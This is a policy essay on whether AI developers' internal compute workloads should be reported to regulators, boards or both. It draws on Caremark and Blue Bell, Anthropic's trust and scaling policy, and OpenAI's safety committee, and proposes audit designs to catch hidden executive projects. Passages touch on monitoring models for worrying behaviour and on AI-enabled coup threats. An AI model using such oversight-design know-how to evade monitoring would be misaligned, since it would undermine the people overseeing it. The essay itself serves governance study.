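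A reporting duty still has some value when nobody checks the reports, because a written falsehood is easier to prosecute than a vague abuse of power, and a company may need help from staff who object to prepare a false report. But a company deciding whether to lie will also consider its chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in 50, the expected cost of a $135 million fine is $2.7 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in about 36 minutes. Raising the chance to one in two would increase the expected cost to $67.5 million with the same maximum fine. The Commission would therefore deter false reports more effectively by inspecting a few hundred randomly chosen jobs than by asking legislators for larger penalties.

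## Should internal workloads be reported to a regulator, to the board or to both?

Companies should probably report internal workloads to both the regulator and the board, though giving both the same record adds less protection than it might seem to. The US and EU schemes provide no direct evidence on this because they required companies to report compute figures only to government, not to their own directors. A chief executive could therefore have approved a notice without telling the board.

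### What the newer rules ask of boards

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives directors a role. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it day to day, monitoring that work and checking that it is adequate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the Code presumes that a large company has done this properly if, among other things, a board committee or similar independent body handles oversight and someone such as the head of internal audit leads the checking.

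One measure mentions compute, requiring a company's management bodies to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk have enough resources, including computational ones. A board that took this seriously would ask how many chip-hours the safety teams got last quarter and what share of the total that was. But it could meet the requirement by asking only about the safety teams, without learning anything about the rest of the cluster.

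California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices in a published framework, but lets each company decide what those practices are. Companies send the state summaries on internal use. The law requires directors to see anonymous staff reports, but not compute figures.

### What directors already owe

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware's courts also hold directors to a duty of oversight, named after the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the system they have.

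The best-known application of this duty is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court considered a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries that killed three people. Inspectors had found problems at the company's plants for years, and managers knew of ten positive tests for listeria in 2014 alone. According to the complaint, a manager had told directors that an outside sanitation audit went well, but the board did not discuss listeria until February 2015, two days after a recall had begun. Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no schedule for the board to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead.

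The directors had argued that government inspectors regularly visited the plants and that managers got the results. Strine rejected this argument because a company can comply with food regulations without its board monitoring food safety. Similarly, a company could send BIS every compute form on time without informing its directors.

The duty is weaker than the Blue Bell case makes it sound. The law firm Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) concluded that the ruling was not a major change in the law. Directors have wide discretion over how detailed their reporting system is, and courts usually dismiss these suits if a system existed but failed. One of the dismissals that Strine cites, from 2007, closely resembles the problem of insiders, because managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options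 from the board's audit committee. The dismissal seems fair to the directors, but it means the duty gives them little reason to look for what executives conceal.

It is debatable whether the board's duty of oversight already covers internal workloads. Agents that break into other organisations expose a developer to lawsuits, so after the summer of 2026 a board with no regular report on its in-house agents would struggle to show it had met the duty. But a report on the agents' safety would probably be enough to meet it, because *Marchand* is about a company's central compliance risks and no law yet requires a company to account for its chips.

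If a statute required companies to report internal workloads to a regulator, a false or missing entry would be a compliance risk, and directors would need some way of hearing about it. The duty would therefore involve the board to some extent, even if the statute never mentioned directors.

But shareholders enforce the *Caremark* duty by suing over losses to the company. If an executive's secret project uses 1 per cent of the company's compute and nobody finds out, shareholders will not sue. If the project makes the company richer, they have little reason to sue even if they find out.

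### What Anthropic's board and trust receive

Anthropic has an unusual outside check on its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment to the trust. The trust elects four of the seven directors. It can also remove them (杨, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*) and block some company decisions (Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026).

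This gives the trust a majority only when all its seats are full. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, listed one of the four seats as vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust, who could not outvote the three elected by shareholders. The shareholder-elected directors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who breaks ties, and his sister Daniela, the president.

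Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out much of what the directors and trustees see. Every three to six months, the company writes a Risk Report covering released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They send the report to the board and the trust, along with criticism from staff.

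Anthropic's board and trust normally receive a Risk Report without having to approve it. They must approve it only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff complaints that the company has broken the policy. The trust gets regular briefings on subjects such as model training and test results. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

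None of these documents has to break down compute by purpose, model or person. A briefing on model training might well mention compute, but the policy does not require it.

Anthropic is aiming for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. It plans to publish noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports. But its policy does not promise that an alert about an executive will go straight to the board. If alerts go to executives first, the system will be much better at catching misconduct by an engineer than by the chief executive.

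Elsewhere, the policy recommends that, once AI can largely automate AI research, developers restrict the ability of all staff, including the chief executive, to get round the rules on internal use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unless others do. But in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard then in force by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to cover.

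### What OpenAI's safety committee receives

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the company and kept the power to halt releases.

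These powers are considerable, but they depend on releases, like most of the duties the EU imposes. OpenAI did not promise to report regularly to the committee on how it uses its chips, so the committee might learn late, or not at all, about a model the company never planned to sell.

### Who would receive what under published proposals

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that outsiders find faults in a released model, which the company often fixes, while a model used in-house gets no such scrutiny. Officials therefore usually learn about a problem with an in-house model only if someone inside the company reports it.

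Several proposals would give outsiders more information, but they differ over who should get it.

| Proposal | What the company would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Shares of each cluster used for training, inference and work other than AI | BIS |
| *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025 | Selected information about internal deployment | An oversight body inside the company, and governments |
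| Charnock and colleagues, 2026 | Models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance | The public, or regulators in private periodic reports |
| Dean and Larsen, 2026 | Compute totals from a log of every workload | The public |

The second proposal's oversight body would be separate from the board of directors and would deal specifically with internal deployment. Otherwise, most of the information would go outside the company, and the board might not see it.

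Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* also recommends sharing information about compute use. It includes both heads of state and company leaders among the people who might use AI to seize power. That is a good argument for more than one recipient, because nobody can know in advance whether the threat will come from the government or the company.

### How the two recipients compare

A regulator is usually more independent of a company's executives than its board is. Directors often know the executives well, and some owe them a great deal. At Blue Bell, the chief executive's father had hired one of the directors, who spent decades at the company. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after the director. The Delaware court doubted that he could judge the chief executive impartially. Anthropic's trust is a serious attempt to solve this problem,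 but the trustees still depend on the company for most of what they know about it.

The board has more formal power over insiders than a regulator does. It can quickly dismiss a chief executive, whereas the European Commission can fine the company or order it to withdraw a product. But a board may be unable to use this power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A compute record showing exactly what an executive had done might have helped directors in that position persuade the staff by giving them specific evidence.

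Neither a regulator nor a board is likely to have much spare technical skill. The AI Office's enforcement unit is small and has many other jobs. Anthropic's trustees include Bernanke and, since October, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Both are able, but neither is known for running AI clusters. Directors can call in the engineer who ran a job and ask what it was for, while a regulator can compare companies. If four developers reported using about a fifth of their compute for in-house agents and another reported 3 per cent, an official would know which one to question, but that company's directors might think 3 per cent was normal.

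The board can also act faster, since it can meet the same day if something alarming appears. The Commission must wait for a company to reply to its findings before imposing a fine, although it can act sooner in urgent cases. The board loses this advantage if directors are informed only every three to six months.

Information about internal workloads could leak from either the board or the regulator. Directors often have other jobs, and some represent investors with stakes in other technology companies. Shareholders can also demand certain board papers, which the Blue Bell plaintiff used to show how little the directors had discussed. A leak from a regulator would probably be worse, because one database would hold the secrets of every leading developer.

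How long reporting lasts depends more on the type of rule than on who receives the reports. President Trump ended the US reporting in a day. Company policies are hardly more stable. Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and the July 2026 version was the ninth. The board must approve changes and consult the trust, but it does not need the trust's consent. Kahn expects the planned stock market listing to put more pressure on Anthropic's governance. Just before the listing, loops expects the company to amend its certificate again to give its founders special voting rights. A statute could protect both kinds of reporting by requiring companies to send the record to their directors as well as to the regulator.

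### If executives misuse compute

Suppose the executive in the invented company hides a private project among the experiments. If the compute report goes only to the board, the executive's own staff probably write it. The directors see a figure for experiments that is only slightly too high and don't question it.

A regulator could check the company's report by sampling jobs, asking cloud providers for invoices or hearing from employees. If it only read the report, it would do no better than the board. The board could order similar checks, but directors who trust the chief executive may feel that this would be an accusation, whereas a regulator could inspect all companies at random without implying that it suspects any of them.

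Executives can also mislead a board without lying. Blue Bell's managers told the board about a favourable audit but left out the positive listeria tests. An AI company's executives could give a long and accurate presentation on the safety of released models but omit a version that does not refuse requests, which a few people had been using heavily.

The best way to prevent this is to stop executives from editing the record. Software could compile it from the job logs, and the head of internal audit could send it directly to a committee of outside directors. That committee, not the chief executive, should have the power to hire and dismiss the head of internal audit. Many listed companies already have a similar arrangement for financial audits. These measures would not correct a false label, but an executive would have to falsify it when the job started, before knowing what the directors would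 ask.

### If officials are the risk

Reporting to a regulator is less attractive when the government is in conflict with the company. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September.

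*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Anthropic would have had reason to worry if the Commerce Department had held a detailed record of its workloads during this dispute, because Commerce and the Pentagon answer to the same president. An entry showing that staff were retraining a model used by the military could have become evidence of the company's influence over it, even if the work was routine. Officials could also have learnt which versions of the models lacked the usual refusals, and might have demanded access to them. A company that expects this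 will keep its entries as vague as it can, which would also make the record less useful for catching insiders.

Giving the directors a copy does not solve this problem, because they can sue the government without a compute record. The law would have to limit what the regulator can do with its copy, such as by barring it from sharing the record with agencies that buy from the company. Such limits can fail. US tax law strictly protects taxpayers' information, but in 2025 the IRS agreed to share some of it with immigration officials.

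Leaving the detailed record with an independent custodian would give stronger protection. The regulator would receive totals by purpose and a hash of the full record, and would need a judge's permission to see the rest. This would delay an urgent investigation by a day or two, which seems acceptable if the record names individual employees and unreleased models.

The directors' copy of the report is much more useful if officials are secretly using the company. Suppose a few officials ask an executive to run many agents for an unlawful surveillance programme. The regulator might see the workload and keep quiet, or be ordered to ignore it. Directors who see 1,000 chips working on an unexplained government project can ask for its legal basis, refuse to continue it or go to court. This works only if the law doesn't let officials exempt the company from informing its board. If the details are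 classified, at least two outside directors should have clearance to read them.

### Sending the same record to both

In a combined design, the head of internal audit would send the record to the outside directors and to the regulator or its custodian at the same time. Any correction would also go to both. The chair of the directors' committee would meet the regulator once or twice a year without executives present, so each could ask what the other had noticed.

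Comparing the board's copy of the record with the regulator's shows only whether the company told them different things. If an executive removes a project before the head of internal audit sends the record, the two copies will match. To find the omission, the board and the regulator have to check the record against other information. The regulator may have the cloud provider's invoices, and the directors know which projects and budgets they approved.

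The benefit therefore depends on how independent their checks are. Suppose the directors have a 20 per cent chance of noticing the executive's project, and the regulator has a 30 per cent chance. If their checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 per cent.

If both rely on the same false label, the chance could be as low as 30 per cent, no better than with the regulator alone. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the regulator should examine evidence the company does not control rather than repeat the directors' review.

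US securities law already has a rule that sends some problems first to the board and then to the regulator. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act at a listed company and management does not deal with it properly, the auditor reports it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, so the board can't hide the problem by doing nothing. A compute rule could similarly require the head of internal audit to report an unexplained workload to the regulator if the directors ignore it.

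The direct cost would be small for a leading developer. Even if keeping the record took ten people at $1 million each per year, Anthropic spends that $10 million on compute and infrastructure in about two hours. The cost would be a greater burden for a smaller company, which is a reason to exempt companies with little compute. Companies would also have to protect one more sensitive document, and engineers would spend some time explaining harmless jobs.

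The more serious objection is that each recipient might assume the other was checking. Blue Bell's directors pointed to government inspectors to defend their own inattention, and officials could similarly rely on a committee's signature. The law could reduce this risk by giving the board and the regulator different tasks. Directors would have to confirm that they knew the purpose of the largest workloads and had questioned any that one person had authorised on an unreleased model. The regulator would sample the jobs and check the totals against outside evidence.

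Directors may also resist the arrangement because it could increase their liability. Without a compute record, they can plausibly say they did not know about a secret project, but a *Caremark* claim against them becomes much stronger if they receive a record that shows the project and consciously ignore it. Their lawyers might respond by asking for a shorter record with fewer names, which is a reason for the law to specify the contents. The risk of liability also suggests that directors would read the record with some care.

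One option is to give the board the full record and let the regulator request it only when it has a specific suspicion. Someone could argue for this by citing the Pentagon dispute as a reason that a private company should not have to give officials a running account of its research. This option would protect the company's secrets, and it may be the best available where the government punishes companies for disagreeing with it. But a regulator that never sees the record will rarely have a specific suspicion, so in practice the company's insiders would answer only to the board.

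The combined design fails if executives and officials are working together and the directors are loyal to them. In that case it would help to add recipients, such as a regulator in another country, which a president cannot silence, though few governments would want a foreign agency to hold such a record. Employees are a more practical choice. Anthropic already promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, and some could tell whether the number of chips listed under "experiments" was plausible. The company could add a table of its compute use to those reports without waiting for a law.
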